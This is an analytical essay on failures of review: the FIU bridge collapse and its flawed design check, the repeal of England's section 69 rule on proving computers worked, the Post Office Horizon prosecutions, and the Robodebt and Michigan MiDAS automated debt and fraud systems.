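Leaving the joints out of the review probably mattered more than leaving out the construction stages. FIGG's model of the complete bridge showed about twice the force that FIGG had designed the joint to resist. A reviewer who compared that force with the joint's strength would have seen a problem without modelling any other stage. FIGG might have replied that the tower would carry the load, but the reviewer could then have asked what would carry it before the tower was built.

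### From the first crack to the collapse

MCM had built the span beside the road. On 24 February 2018, workers removing the temporary supports from under it heard a loud crack and found a break in the concrete at the joint. On 10 March, contractors moved the 950-ton span onto its piers. A crew had tightened two steel rods inside the sloping member for the move and loosened them afterwards, as planned. The cracks then grew much worse, and some became over half an inch wide, more than 40 times the width engineers usually accept in reinforced concrete.

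On 12 March MCM sent FIGG photographs and wrote that some of the cracks were "rather large and/or of concern". FIGG answered the next day that the cracks were not a safety issue. It recommended retightening the rods, because the cracks had been smaller before the crew loosened them. But tightening the rods pushed the member outwards 1.6 times as hard as it pressed the joint together. It also could not restore concrete that had already cracked and shifted.

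A change to the design would have needed another independent review. FIGG's chief engineer on the project did not think the repair was a change, because it returned the bridge to an earlier condition. The NTSB rejected that reasoning because the span now rested on different supports and the joint was badly damaged. By classing the repair as no change, FIGG exempted it from review when a second opinion was most urgent.

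FIGG presented its plan to tighten the rods at a meeting on the morning of 15 March. Bolton, Perez and Associates, which inspected the construction for FIU, asked for an independent review of the repairs before the work went ahead. It learned at the same meeting that the tightening was about to begin, and its specialist inspector was not on site. The crew had just finished tightening the rods when the bridge collapsed at 1:46 p.m. onto cars waiting at a red light. One worker and five people in vehicles died.

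FIU, FDOT, MCM and Bolton, Perez all knew about the cracks, but none of them closed the road. Many people could also have stopped the work. In a separate statement, NTSB vice chairman Bruce Landsberg wrote that each organisation seemed to have assumed the bridge was safe if FIGG's engineer said so.

### FIGG's defence

ENR reported that FIGG and MCM accused each other of causing the collapse. The best evidence for FIGG is investigators' finding that MCM had not deliberately roughened the surface of the joint. FDOT's standard specification required builders to roughen hardened concrete before pouring more on top, and FIGG had assumed a surface with quarter-inch ridges in its calculations. In MCM's favour, FIGG's drawings specified the quarter-inch roughening at some other joints but not at this one.

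The NTSB answered that even a roughened joint would have been too weak and "could have failed". The FHWA's figure of 1,130 supports this, because it already assumes the friction of a rough surface. The figure does not prove that a rough joint would have given way that day. The joint at the south end failed the FHWA's test by an even wider margin, yet it held because there was more concrete around it. MCM's smooth surface may therefore have contributed to the collapse, but the design was unsafe even with a rough surface.

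FIGG also insisted that the bridge had backups because there were many rods and cables inside the concrete. The NTSB accepted that these gave some protection within each part, but the span still depended on every member of its single truss.

### Would a full review have found the error?

The NTSB concluded that the collapse "might have been prevented" if FDOT's manual had required a qualified reviewer to check the forces at every joint. OSHA, as quoted by ENR, thought Louis Berger "could have discovered" the weakness by checking the main span on its own.

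Four FHWA engineers each modelled the bridge with different software, and their figures for the push on this joint differed by only about 2%. All four figures were far above FIGG's estimate of the joint's strength, even though that estimate was too high. A competent reviewer who calculated the push would very likely have seen that the joint was too weak, even without noticing FIGG's mistake about friction.

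A qualified firm that did all the work in the contract would probably have found the error, but there are reasons for doubt. The FHWA engineers had the advantage of knowing which joint had failed. Louis Berger lacked staff with the required experience, so restoring its fee might not have been enough. FIGG might also have dismissed the finding. In June 2016 FDOT had told it to pay particular attention to sliding forces at the joints through all phases of tightening the rods. FIGG replied that its final design would verify the stresses at each step, but the error remained. FDOT's advice was general, though, so FIGG could answer it with a promise. A reviewer whose figure was twice FIGG's could have refused to sign until somebody explained the difference.

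### What Florida changed

In July 2019 Florida passed a law requiring FDOT to review the design plans of any transport project on, over or under its land, whoever pays for it. In its report that October, the NTSB recommended that reviewers of complex bridges check the forces at every joint and show their state approval letter before certifying a design. It also called for closing the road and fully supporting the bridge as soon as anyone finds structural cracks during construction.

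FDOT has since tightened several of its rules. Its design manual (FDOT, 2021) puts any type of structure that is not on a list of simpler ones in category 2, unless the state structures office exempts it. Its training slides (FDOT, 2024) require review certificates at both 90% and 100% completion. FDOT had waived the 90% certificate for the FIU bridge. Designs, now including those for footbridges, must come from a firm that FDOT has approved in advance. The state structures office must also review every category 2 design.

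These measures address the missing approval and the missing certificate, but none of the NTSB's recommendations changed who chooses and pays the reviewer. If the bridge's owner hired the reviewer directly, a reviewer who needed more time to check the joints would at least be asking the party responsible for the bridge after it is built.

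## The end of the duty to prove that a computer worked

Louis Berger certified the plans of the Florida bridge without checking the joint that broke. Criminal courts in England and Wales also once relied on certificates to assure them that computers were working. Until 2000, anyone who wanted to use a computer printout as evidence first had to show that the computer had been operating properly. Parliament then dropped this requirement, and in the following years the Post Office used figures from faulty accounting software to prosecute hundreds of people who ran its branches. Critics often blame the repeal for the resulting convictions, with some justification, but the courts had already made the requirement so easy to meet that keeping it might have protected few of the defendants.

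### What section 69 required

Section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 covered statements in computer-produced documents. A court could not admit such a statement as evidence unless the side relying on it showed that:

- there were no reasonable grounds to believe that improper use of the computer had made the statement inaccurate; and
- the computer had been operating properly at all material times, or any fault had not affected the document or its accuracy.

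A certificate signed by someone responsible for running the computer could be enough. It stated that the computer met these conditions, to the best of that person's knowledge and belief, though the court could still call for a live witness. The defence had to meet the same requirement for its own computer evidence.

The duty sensibly placed the checking on the side better able to do it. A bank that accuses a customer of fraud has the computer, the fault records and the staff who understand them, while the customer has only a bank statement. Christie (2023), in *The Law Commission and section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984*, describes the case of a police officer named Munden, who told his bank that money had disappeared from his account. The bank's records led to his conviction in 1994 for attempted deception. On appeal, the defence questioned those records, the bank refused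 to supply supporting evidence, and the prosecution had to drop the charge. The Cambridge computer scientist Ross Anderson later wrote that many successful challenges to computer evidence, including this one, had depended on section 69.

By then, however, the House of Lords, then the highest court, had lowered the standard. In *R v Shephard* (1992), the Lords allowed a store detective with no technical expertise to vouch for a shop's till. Lord Griffiths said it would "very rarely be necessary to call an expert". Usually, somebody who knew what the computer was supposed to do could tell the court that it was doing it. But a store detective who can see that a till adds up prices cannot tell whether its software records every sale correctly, so for everyday systems section 69 had become close to a nominal check. Michael Turner, a forensic computer examiner, warned in letters to the trade press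 that courts would now assume "it's been printed by a computer, so it must be true".

### The case for repeal

The Law Commission, which advises the government on law reform, proposed repealing the section in 1995 and recommended repeal in 1997. It believed that most computer errors are either immediately obvious or caused by people entering wrong data, which proof that the computer was working properly would not reveal. Certification was also becoming impractical as systems grew more complicated, and people who received a printout from someone else's computer could not vouch for a machine they had never seen. The Commission also found it illogical that the section did not apply when an expert witness relied on a computer.

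Proving compliance also took up court time. In one five-week trial in 1995, the court spent 15 to 20 hours hearing evidence on whether the prosecution had satisfied section 69. If the court sat for five hours a day, that was 12% to 16% of the trial. The Commission feared that defence lawyers could raise "smoke-screens" about the fallibility of computers in general.

Paul Boateng, the Home Office minister who took the repeal through committee in 1999, complained that even till receipts needed certificates. His better argument was that the rule could hurt innocent people, because a defendant might be unable to use a computer record that proved his innocence if he could not show that the computer was reliable. Boateng added that Scotland, New Zealand, the United States and Canada had no separate scheme for computer evidence and appeared to have had no trouble without one.

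The Post Office (1995), which brought its own prosecutions, wrote to the Commission in July to support the repeal of section 69. It called the section "somewhat onerous from a prosecution viewpoint" and said the requirements could hamper prosecutions. In a second letter, in October, it said that many sub-postmasters, the people who run local branches, now kept their accounts on a computer that nobody else used. If the Post Office accused one of them of theft, the accused was often the only person who could vouch for the computer. Without an admission or other direct evidence, the case might fail.

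The difficulty was real, because a rule that lets the accused block the evidence by keeping quiet will stop sound prosecutions as well as unsound ones. Such a rule depends on who can testify, not on whether the software works. But the letter is good evidence that section 69 still had some force, since the Post Office would probably not have complained about a rule that never hindered its prosecutions.

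The Commission concluded that the section "serves no useful purpose" and recommended repealing it without a replacement. Most people who responded on this point agreed. The complaints about the trouble the section caused came from the Post Office, BT, the Crown Prosecution Service, the tax authority and the trade department, which were all more likely to rely on computer evidence than to face it as defendants.

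### What the Commission's experts had really said

Christie, a software testing consultant, went back to the experts the Commission had cited on computers and found that none supported its recommendation.

The claim that most errors are obvious or come from bad data came from Colin Tapper, an Oxford law professor, who was criticising a statute on civil cases for admitting computer records too easily. In another article that the Commission used, he complained about the civil rules but called the result "satisfactory in the case of criminal proceedings".

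Stephen Castell, who had studied computer evidence for the Treasury, recommended repealing section 69, but not "in isolation". He also wanted an official body to draw up standards for how organisations design, secure and manage their systems, so that courts would have some reason to trust the output.

Alistair Kelman and Richard Sizer had proposed a stricter procedure in a 1982 book. The person in charge of a computer would swear a statement in seven parts, covering their own qualifications, the system's components, the quality of those components, the testing of any custom software, the logging of updates, security, and how the particular printout was produced. An organisation could write the first six parts in advance and add the seventh when a case arose. Castell and Kelman told Christie that the Commission had misrepresented them.

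Christie makes a strong case that the Commission misread its sources, but the Commission could still have been right about section 69. He writes that Lord Griffiths had already made the section "ineffective as a safeguard", which is close to saying that it served no useful purpose. The Commission's worse mistake was to consider only keeping or abolishing the section. All three sources had suggested that courts should examine a system's reliability more closely, but the Commission never discussed a replacement that would make them do so.

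It also seems to have thought of computers as simple instruments. Its 1997 report mentions drink-driving evidence eight times and software once. Boateng likewise compared computers to traffic lights and speedometers. A speedometer does one job, which a mechanic can test against a known speed, but a large accounting system can work for years and then go wrong when a clerk presses certain keys in an unusual order.

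### Who had to find the fault in Horizon

Since the repeal took effect in 2000, courts have presumed that a computer was operating correctly unless there is evidence to the contrary. The Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) explains that the defence can rebut this presumption by showing that the software may not have been working, and the prosecution must then prove that it was. The Law Commission had reasoned that it might take "very little" to rebut the presumption, because a court could not demand more evidence than a person in the defendant's position could produce.

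Tracy Felstead, a Post Office worker, was accused over a shortfall in Horizon, an accounting system built by Fujitsu. Her lawyers found an expert, Michael Turner, who had warned about *Shephard* nine years earlier. Turner drew up a detailed request for Horizon data. The Post Office asked who would pay for it and suggested a cost of £20,000. Felstead could not afford that, and Turner never gave evidence. In 2002, when she was 19, the court convicted her and sent her to prison.

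Legal aid did not solve the problem, because defence teams had to submit three quotes from experts to get funding and the rates were low, according to research from 2023 that Christie cites. Even a well-funded defendant could not have found some of the faults from inside a branch. With one Horizon bug, the user's screen showed that the branch's accounts balanced while the central system recorded a shortfall for which the user was liable.

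Prosecutors could appeal to the system's general success. At the trial of Seema Misra in 2010, the prosecution barrister conceded that any computer has glitches, perhaps serious ones, but argued that Horizon "has got to work" because it served 14,000 post offices and handled 14 million transactions a day, and the Post Office would fall apart if it didn't.

This argument has the same weakness as a high approval rate. If Horizon had got one transaction in a million wrong, it would have made about 5,000 errors a year. Prosecutors also start with the branches that have shortfalls rather than choosing branches at random. If theft caused a shortfall at 20 of the 14,000 branches in one year, and software caused one at another 20, Horizon would have worked properly at 99.86% of branches, but half of the sub-postmasters with an unexplained shortfall would be innocent.

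The Ministry of Justice accepts that courts wrongly convicted hundreds of sub-postmasters on false evidence from Horizon. *UK Government Seeks Expert Views On Computer Evidence* (Biles, 2025) puts the number of prosecutions at more than 700. In 2021 the Court of Appeal cleared 39 people, including Felstead. It held that Horizon's reliability had been essential to the prosecutions, that fair trials had not been possible, and that prosecuting these people at all had been an affront to the public conscience. Parliament quashed hundreds more convictions by statute in 2024, and others may follow. The benefits department prosecuted about 100 sub-postmasters for benefit fraud, with the Post Office's support, according to Computer Weekly's *'It beggars belief' as DWP 'drags its heels' over subpostmaster prosecutions reviews* (2026).

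### Would section 69 have prevented the convictions?

Christie points out that the repeal coincided almost exactly with the start of the Horizon prosecutions. The Post Office was also installing Horizon at about the same time, so the dates alone cannot separate the effect of the new law from that of the new software.

Under section 69 as Lord Griffiths had interpreted it, the Post Office would have needed a witness who was familiar with Horizon and willing to say that it was working. When a village branch used a stand-alone computer, that witness was often the accused, but for Horizon the Post Office could call its own managers or someone from Fujitsu. A Fujitsu engineer did give evidence for the prosecution at Misra's trial, and the jury convicted her. A judge in the 1990s would very likely have admitted the Horizon figures.

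Some branches used an older program called Capture for their accounts during the 1990s, when section 69 was still in force. Cases based on Capture are therefore a partial test of whether the old requirement protected defendants. In 1998 a jury convicted Patricia Owen, who ran a branch in Kent, of theft after Capture showed shortfalls. The Criminal Cases Review Commission, which investigates possible miscarriages of justice, later sent her case to the Court of Appeal. Section 69 did not prevent a conviction in this disputed case. Nobody knows how many cases the Post Office dropped because it could not satisfy section 69, since those left no conviction to review.

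A rule about admitting evidence also does little to protect people who confess. The Post Office's October letter made an exception for cases with admissions. Many of the Horizon defendants pleaded guilty, so in their cases the prosecution never had to show its printouts to a jury.

The government long defended the presumption. In May 2022 the justice minister James Cartlidge told the Commons that the government had no plans to review it, because it applied widely and was "rebuttable if there is evidence to the contrary". On this view the fault lay with disclosure, because defendants had a legal way to challenge Horizon but could not use it without material that the Post Office failed to hand over. Felstead's case fits this explanation well. Christie also accepts that full disclosure of known defects could make rebuttal possible.

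But the presumption probably made the failures of disclosure worse. A prosecutor who had to prove that a system works would have to ask the supplier about its faults before the trial. The presumption gives the prosecutor less reason to ask, and the defence may not know which records to request. It also shifts costs to the defence. When Turner wanted the Horizon data, the Post Office could treat providing it as a £20,000 favour to the defence rather than part of the cost of bringing the case. Governments have put benefit claimants in a similar position by asking them to disprove a debt.

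Section 69 in its weakened form might therefore have saved a few defendants, mainly where the Post Office could find no willing witness. Kelman and Sizer's seven statements would probably have done more, because they would have required someone to describe on oath how Fujitsu tested Horizon and logged changes to it. A careless or dishonest witness could still have sworn a misleading statement, but the defence would have had specific claims to challenge.

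### Attempts to bring the duty back

Between January and April 2025, the Ministry of Justice asked for evidence on the presumption. It wanted to know whether the presumption was still fit for purpose, how hard it was to rebut, and what should replace it.

Members of the House of Lords then tried to change the law themselves. Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026), a transcript of proceedings in February, records the Labour peer Baroness Chakrabarti's proposal to reinstate section 69. She argued that the presumption in effect reversed the burden of proof in some criminal cases, and that deepfakes made it more dangerous. She withdrew the amendment after the minister, Baroness Levitt, offered to keep listening.

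Chakrabarti returned in March with a narrower version that would have abolished the presumption but required proof of reliability only where somebody could reasonably challenge the evidence. According to Parallel Parliament, the Conservative Lord Keen complained that the government had had long enough, since its call for evidence had closed almost a year earlier.

Lord Arbuthnot, a longstanding campaigner for the sub-postmasters, had left a meeting with Levitt believing that she wanted to act through the Criminal Procedure Rules, which govern how criminal courts run their cases. According to Parallel Parliament's report of the debate, he also described a letter in which she wrote that French courts require proof that digital evidence is reliable and unaltered, German courts require systems to have met formal test protocols, and India has a strict statutory process for authentication. Arbuthnot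 said that criminal justice in those countries had "not ground to a halt". That is a fair answer to the claim that any such duty is unworkable, though a summary in a letter gives little idea of how strictly the courts apply these rules. Chakrabarti withdrew this amendment too, and the bill became law without it.

On 1 May, the committee that writes the rules discussed the "potentially severe consequences" of having to establish, in every case with computer output, that the computer worked (Criminal Procedure Rule Committee, *Meeting on Friday 1st May, 2026*, 2026). The worry is understandable, because courts deal with large numbers of driving offences, many of which depend on an electronic device, and almost any serious case now includes material from a phone. The objection applies much more to Chakrabarti's February amendment than to her March one, which did not ask for proof in every case.

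The committee approved a more modest change and asked ministers to consult the peers who had spoken in the debates. The new rules would encourage lawyers to comply with two existing sections of the Criminal Justice Act 2003. Section 117 sets conditions for using business records as evidence. Section 129 applies when a machine's output depends on information from a person, and requires proof that the information was accurate. Both help guard against bad data, which the Law Commission thought was the main problem. But Horizon's fault was in how the software processed data, and neither section requires anyone to prove that software did this correctly.

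Procedure rules may not be able to do much more. At the Criminal Procedure Rule Committee's *Meeting on Friday 12th June, 2026* (2026), members agreed that their rules could not determine whether expert evidence was admissible, because the common law governs that. The presumption about computers also comes from the common law. Computer evidence was not on the meeting's agenda. The next set of amendments, *The Criminal Procedure (Amendment) (No. 2) Rules 2026*, mostly came into force on 5 October and did not change the hearsay rules, where the new provisions would go.

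### Requiring proof for some software only

Most current proposals are designed to avoid a return to certificates for till receipts. They differ in their criteria for deciding which evidence needs proof.

| Proposal | Horizon accounts | Breathalyser reading | Text message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinstate section 69 | Proof needed | Proof needed | Probably needed |
| Ministry of Justice's suggested scope | Covered by reform | Exempt | Exempt |
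| Three tiers, by type of technology | Probably middle tier | Probably lightest tier | Probably exempt |
| Chakrabarti's March amendment | Only if open to reasonable challenge | Only if open to reasonable challenge | Only if open to reasonable challenge |

The Ministry of Justice would separate evidence that software generates, such as output from accounting systems and automatic fraud detectors, from evidence that a device merely captures or records, such as photographs, emails and text messages. The first category would have covered Horizon. It would also cover records from the handheld devices that hospital staff use to log their contact with patients, which is sensible. Christie mentions a case at the Princess of Wales Hospital in which 70 nurses faced discipline, and some faced criminal charges, on the basis of unreliable computer evidence.

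The boundary is not always clear. The ministry would exempt reports of what police have extracted from a mobile phone, yet software has to find, decode and arrange that material. A breathalyser also calculates its reading. There may be good reasons to exempt breathalysers, such as official approval and regular testing, but the exemption would then be justified because somebody has already checked the device, not because it only records.

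*PROBabLE Futures Submission in response to Call for Evidence* (Lawal, Paul and colleagues, 2025), from law researchers at Northumbria and Leicester, comes closer to that reasoning. It suggests three tiers: complex probabilistic systems, semi-automated technologies, and regulated devices that follow fixed rules. Courts would look harder at software that is complicated, opaque or unregulated. The submission also proposes moving the burden of proof to the prosecution and its experts. But it is dangerous to rank software by how advanced it is. Horizon was an accounting program, not an artificial intelligence, and a court worried about AI might have accepted it with little scrutiny.

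American rule-makers are having similar trouble. Utah brought in a rule on machine-generated evidence in March 2026. In its *Report to the Standing Committee* (2026), the federal Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules recommended no action yet on a proposed national rule, which it had revised and wanted to study further.

Chakrabarti's March amendment avoids the problem of classifying software. A court could admit computer evidence if nobody challenged it, if nobody reasonably could, or if the court was reasonably satisfied that it was reliable. A disputed Horizon balance could therefore need proof of reliability, but an undisputed text message would not. The amendment's effect would depend largely on what judges accepted as a reasonable challenge. If a sub-postmaster had to identify a bug first, she would be no better off than Felstead. If she only had to deny taking the money and point out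 that the only evidence of a loss came from the computer, the Post Office would have had to open its records.

Requiring proof more often would not necessarily mean preparing it from scratch each time. Most of Kelman and Sizer's seven statements describe the system rather than the individual case, so the Post Office could have prepared them once for Horizon, updated them as Fujitsu changed the software, and used them in every prosecution.

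## Benefit debts raised without a caseworker's review

A sub-postmaster accused over a Horizon shortfall had to show that the computer might be wrong. The Australian government's Robodebt scheme put hundreds of thousands of current and former benefit recipients in much the same position between 2015 and 2019. A computer estimated how much the government had overpaid them, and they had to repay that amount unless they could supply evidence to the contrary. Officials had pursued overpayments for years before Robodebt, but a caseworker used to investigate before anyone received a bill.

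### What caseworkers used to do

In Australia, the benefit a person can claim for a fortnight depends on what they earn in that fortnight, so recipients report their earnings as they go. Employers separately tell the tax office what they have paid each worker, often as a single figure for the year. The Department of Human Services, which paid the benefits through its Centrelink service, compared the two sets of records and found about 300,000 mismatches a year, according to *Centrelink's automated debt raising and recovery system* (Glenn, 2017). Glenn was then acting Commonwealth Ombudsman, the official who investigates complaints against the federal government.

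A mismatch did not prove an overpayment. A woman who worked until Christmas, lost her job and then claimed benefit would have earned far more that year than she had declared to Centrelink, quite properly. The department therefore ranked the mismatches by risk and gave the worst 20,000 or so to caseworkers, who worked through each one in stages:

1. The caseworker looked in the file for an explanation and, if necessary, contacted the recipient.
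2. If an overpayment still seemed likely, the caseworker sent a legal notice requiring payslips or similar documents.
3. If these did not settle the matter, the caseworker used the department's legal powers to get payroll records from the employer.
4. The caseworker entered the earnings for each fortnight into a calculation program, and raised a debt only if the result showed an overpayment.

About a fifth of the people contacted turned out to owe nothing.

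Sometimes nobody could find the fortnightly figures, perhaps because the employer had gone out of business. Department guidelines let the caseworker use income averaging, which spreads the annual figure evenly over the period, but only after trying "every possible means" of getting the actual fortnightly figures. According to the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), an investigation of six people involved in Robodebt, Australian agencies had used averaging in this way for more than 30 years. This limited use apparently produced few overestimates and few complaints, though people are unlikely to complain about the method if they never learn how officials calculated their debt.

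The old process was careful but slow, and left about 280,000 mismatches a year unexamined. Some of the people involved had certainly been overpaid, so the department had a real problem to solve.

### Which tasks disappeared

In 2014 Human Services officials proposed going through 866,857 mismatches from three past tax years. After a pilot in 2015, staff applied the new rules by hand to 100,000 cases, and the online system went into full operation in September 2016. It was soon sending 20,000 letters a week, about the number of cases caseworkers had investigated in a year.

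| Task | Before Robodebt | Online system, late 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing cases | The riskiest 20,000 or so a year | 783,000 planned for 2016–17 |
| Looking for an innocent explanation | Caseworker read the file and contacted the recipient | Recipient had to explain online |
| Finding fortnightly earnings | Recipient, then employer | Recipient only |
| Income averaging | Last resort | Automatic wherever figures were missing |

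The department relied on recipients to do the checking that caseworkers had done. Its letter asked them to go online and confirm or correct their earnings. If they did not reply, left gaps or agreed with the annual figure, the computer averaged that figure and calculated a debt. Many people agreed because the annual figure was right, without realising how the computer would use it.

A Royal Commission, a public inquiry with powers to compel evidence, reported on the scheme in July 2023. Its overview, reproduced at length in barnoldlaw's *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023), explains how hard it was for recipients to document their past earnings, a task that had passed to them from caseworkers. The department asked for earnings from as long as five years earlier, although its own website had told people to keep payslips for six months. It sent letters to old addresses and deliberately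 left the compliance team's telephone number off them to push people online. Unlike caseworkers, recipients had no power to require a former employer to provide payroll records.

The pilot results suggested that the department would rely on the tax office's annual figure for about 80% of people. Only 40% contacted the department after the first letter, and half of those went ahead with that figure. By 27 January 2017, the department had raised averaged debts against 99,404 people, or 76% of those who had gone through the online system.

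Caseworkers had also done work that nobody seems to have listed when designing the replacement. The computer sometimes treated two versions of an employer's name as different employers and counted the same wages twice. It also counted some allowances that it should have ignored, and at times deleted income that people had already declared. A person reviewing the file would have had a good chance of spotting these mistakes. But a Centrelink employee told a journalist in January 2017 that staff were not allowed to check the computer's results against evidence the department already held, according to Self Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts*. The department called the employee's claims incorrect but also introduced a manual check, which the commission took as a tacit admission that some of the claims were true.

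Ms H, who complained to the Ombudsman, had told Centrelink that she stopped working for a business in November 2010. The computer spread her pay from that business across the whole financial year and produced a debt of A$5,874.53. When she objected, a compliance officer wrongly decided that she had worked there all year, and a debt collector demanded the full amount. The department eventually reduced the debt to zero. The officer's error shows that caseworkers can make mistakes too, but the officer was defending a debt that the computer had already raised.

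The cost of the old process also protected people. Because investigations were expensive, the department kept them for those most likely to owe money. Glenn warned that the cases remaining for the online system were generally lower risk than the first 100,000, and so might include more people who owed nothing.

### How averaging creates a false debt

Suppose someone earns A$2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights of the year and nothing in the other 13, when she rightly claims benefit. Averaging her A$26,000 over the year assigns A$1,000 to each fortnight, so she appears to have earned a wage while she was out of work.

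The size of the debt depends on the benefit rules. This example uses simplified rules, under which the full benefit is A$500 a fortnight, the first A$100 of earnings does not affect it, and each further dollar reduces it by 50 cents. Averaged earnings of A$1,000 would reduce the benefit by A$450. The second column below shows a man with the same annual pay who claims the benefit during the fortnights when he is working and hides his wages.

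| | Claims while out of work | Claims while working and hides it |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit received in 13 fortnights | A$6,500 | A$6,500 |
| Actual earnings in each of them | A$0 | A$2,000 |
| True overpayment | A$0 | A$6,500 |
| Averaged earnings in each of them | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |
| Overpayment according to averaging | A$5,850 | A$5,850 |

Averaging gives an honest claimant and a dishonest one the same debt because it ignores when they worked, which is the only difference between them. The caseworker had asked for payslips and payroll records to establish those dates. The department could also add a 10% penalty, which would raise the woman's false debt to A$6,435.

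Averaging works for people who earn the same amount every fortnight, and it sometimes favours the recipient, as it does for the cheat here. In 2014 Human Services calculated that it would increase debts by 13% overall. That total understates the overcharging, because undercharging some people offsets part of it.

Six of the complaints that Glenn describes show how large the individual errors could be. The computer calculated debts totalling A$20,597, which manual reassessment reduced by 92% to A$1,717. People with badly wrong debts are more likely to complain, so the 92% figure is not a reliable estimate for the whole scheme.

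### The unlawful method and the missing check

Robodebt had two separate faults. It averaged people's income, although the law based benefits on actual fortnightly income, and the department no longer investigated cases before raising debts.

Putting a caseworker back would not have made the method lawful. From July 2015, before the online system began, staff applied the new rules themselves and still relied on the annual figure when people did not respond. The Mandarin's *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report* describes how Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, raised concerns about averaging with her supervisor in early 2016, but the scheme continued. An employee who follows a bad formula produces the same wrong debt as a computer unless she is allowed to depart from it.

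Automation did not have to produce false debts. Glenn found that the online system could calculate a debt correctly if it had the right fortnightly earnings. The department could have used a computer to request payroll records from employers and calculate the debts, and kept its staff for the difficult cases, though this would have saved less money.

Once caseworkers stopped investigating, averaging went from an exception to the usual method, and automation multiplied the errors. Even if caseworkers had averaged in every case, they would have needed about five years to raise 99,404 averaged debts. The averaged debts that caseworkers had raised earlier were not necessarily sound either. The commission thought averaging alone could never prove a debt, although caseworkers had often had the recipient's agreement that the averaged figure was about right.

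Glenn saw less of a problem in 2017. About 20% of people contacted under Robodebt turned out to owe nothing, roughly the same share as under the old process, and he objected to critics who called this an error rate. He was right that asking someone to explain a mismatch is not an accusation. But the similar percentages are a poor measure of accuracy, because they count only the people who cleared themselves. The other 80% mostly had debts based on actual earnings under the old process, whereas under Robodebt many had debts based on averages, including people who had never seen the letter. Glenn also found that the department had not estimated how many debts were too high, and suggested that it test a sizeable sample.

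### What officials knew about the law

The Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits policy, asked its own staff about averaging before the scheme began. Their policy advice, given in November 2014, was that averaging "does not accord with legislation" and that the resulting debts could not be defended in a tribunal or court. In December an in-house lawyer added that such debts might not be consistent with the law.

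Human Services relied on internal reviews and appeals to catch wrong debts after raising them. The National Anti-Corruption Commission quotes evidence that discussions with the department's lawyers ended in a consensus that these processes already dealt with the risk. But people who do not know how the department calculated a debt have little reason to appeal. The policy advice had also warned that the proposal might discourage appeals, and that officials would have to investigate any debt fully if someone asked for a review. Averaged debts would therefore have remained in place mainly for people who did not challenge them.

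A brief to ministers in February 2015 acknowledged that the plan would need a change in the law. The version that went to the Cabinet in March did not mention averaging and stated that officials would assess income the same way as before. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that Mark Withnell, a Human Services manager, had intentionally misled Social Services officials while they were preparing that proposal. It also found that Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary at Social Services, had intentionally misled the Ombudsman's 2017 investigation. It cleared the other four people it investigated and concluded there was not enough admissible evidence to prosecute Withnell or Wilson.

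In April 2017, the Ombudsman's office relied on this incomplete information and accepted that the scheme was operating lawfully. The scheme continued for more than two years, until the government's Solicitor-General advised in September 2019 that parts of the averaging process were unlawful.

### Michigan's automatic fraud findings

In October 2013 Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency began using MiDAS, the automatic fraud system mentioned in the first section. Fraud is a more serious accusation than overpayment because it means the claimant intended to deceive, and a conflict between two records cannot establish that. Michigan's fraud penalties were also the highest in the United States, at four times the sum in question.

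Government Technology reported that state officials refused to explain why MiDAS had accused so many innocent people. They would neither confirm nor deny that errors had entered the data when the agency moved it from a 30-year-old mainframe. If so, a better decision rule might not have prevented the false accusations, but an employee who compared the accusation with the claimant's documents might have noticed the error.

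The agency later reviewed 22,427 fraud findings that the computer had made alone and found no fraud in 20,965 of them, or 93%, according to Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at false unemployment claims* (2017). It then began reviewing about 28,000 cases in which staff had played some part. Halfway through, it had reversed 44% of those reviewed, Associated Press (2017) reported. Staff involvement had not prevented these roughly 6,000 mistaken fraud findings.

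### How much the staff helped

How strongly the fall from 93% to 44% supports human review depends on whether the two groups of cases started out alike. If they did, staff would have had to reject about 94% of false accusations to achieve it, as the first section showed. But staff might, for example, have received more of the cases in which a claimant had answered the agency's questions. The table shows how the 94% figure changes with the share of false accusations among the cases staff received, assuming that they let every true accusation through.

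| False accusations before staff saw the cases | False accusations staff must have rejected to reach 44% |
|---|---|
| 93% | 94% |
| 75% | 74% |
| 50% | 21% |
| 44% | None |

To choose between these rows, the agency would need to know how many accusations its staff had dropped. Its review could not show this because it covered only people who had received a fraud penalty and had not appealed. The agency's phrase "some level of staff involvement" could also mean anything from a proper investigation to a click.

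Staff involvement probably did help in Michigan, since the mix of cases is unlikely to explain the whole gap. But the Australian complaints are better evidence of what makes a review useful. Debts fell sharply when an officer worked from payslips. Officers who applied the averaging rules to the annual figure had no more information than the computer used, so they could not distinguish the woman in the example from the man.

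### Repayments, and what replaced each system

Australia stopped raising debts solely from averaged income in November 2019, and in 2020 it reduced to zero every debt that relied even partly on averaging. According to the Royal Commission extracts published by Self Employed Australia, the government repaid A$746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off debts totalling A$1.751 billion. *Accountability and justice*, an earlier report, gives similar figures and estimates that the scheme raised unlawful debts against about 433,000 people in all. The commission also knew of a number of people who had killed themselves after the department raised debts against them.

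The government settled a class action for A$112 million in November 2020, on the day the trial was due to begin. Victims sought more after the Royal Commission revealed what officials had known. In June 2026 a judge approved a further settlement of A$548.5 million (SBS News, *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved*, 2026). About 125,000 claimants will share A$475 million of this, an average of A$3,800 each. Parliament passed a bill in September to help carry out the settlement (OPAX, *Knox Class Action (Facilitation) Bill 2026*, 2026). The payments will not be taxed or counted as income when officials assess benefits. The company that funded the lawsuit has appealed over its own share (Caulfield, *Robodebt class action funder goes to appeals court over payout*, 2026).

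SBS News puts the total cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion. That seems to include the cancelled debts, which together with the two settlements come to A$2.41 billion, so much of the total is money the government was never entitled to. Even so, ministers had expected the package of measures that contained Robodebt to save A$1.7 billion over five years.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended a consistent legal framework for automated government decisions, with published algorithms and a clear way for people to seek review. It also recommended a body with the power to audit such systems and a return to a six-year limit on recovering benefit debts. The Australian Government accepted all the recommendations, though some only in principle. Changes to how departments prepare budget proposals and answer the Ombudsman are already in place. Cabinet papers should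 now include any legal advice on whether a proposal needs a new law, which would have made the omission of March 2015 much harder.

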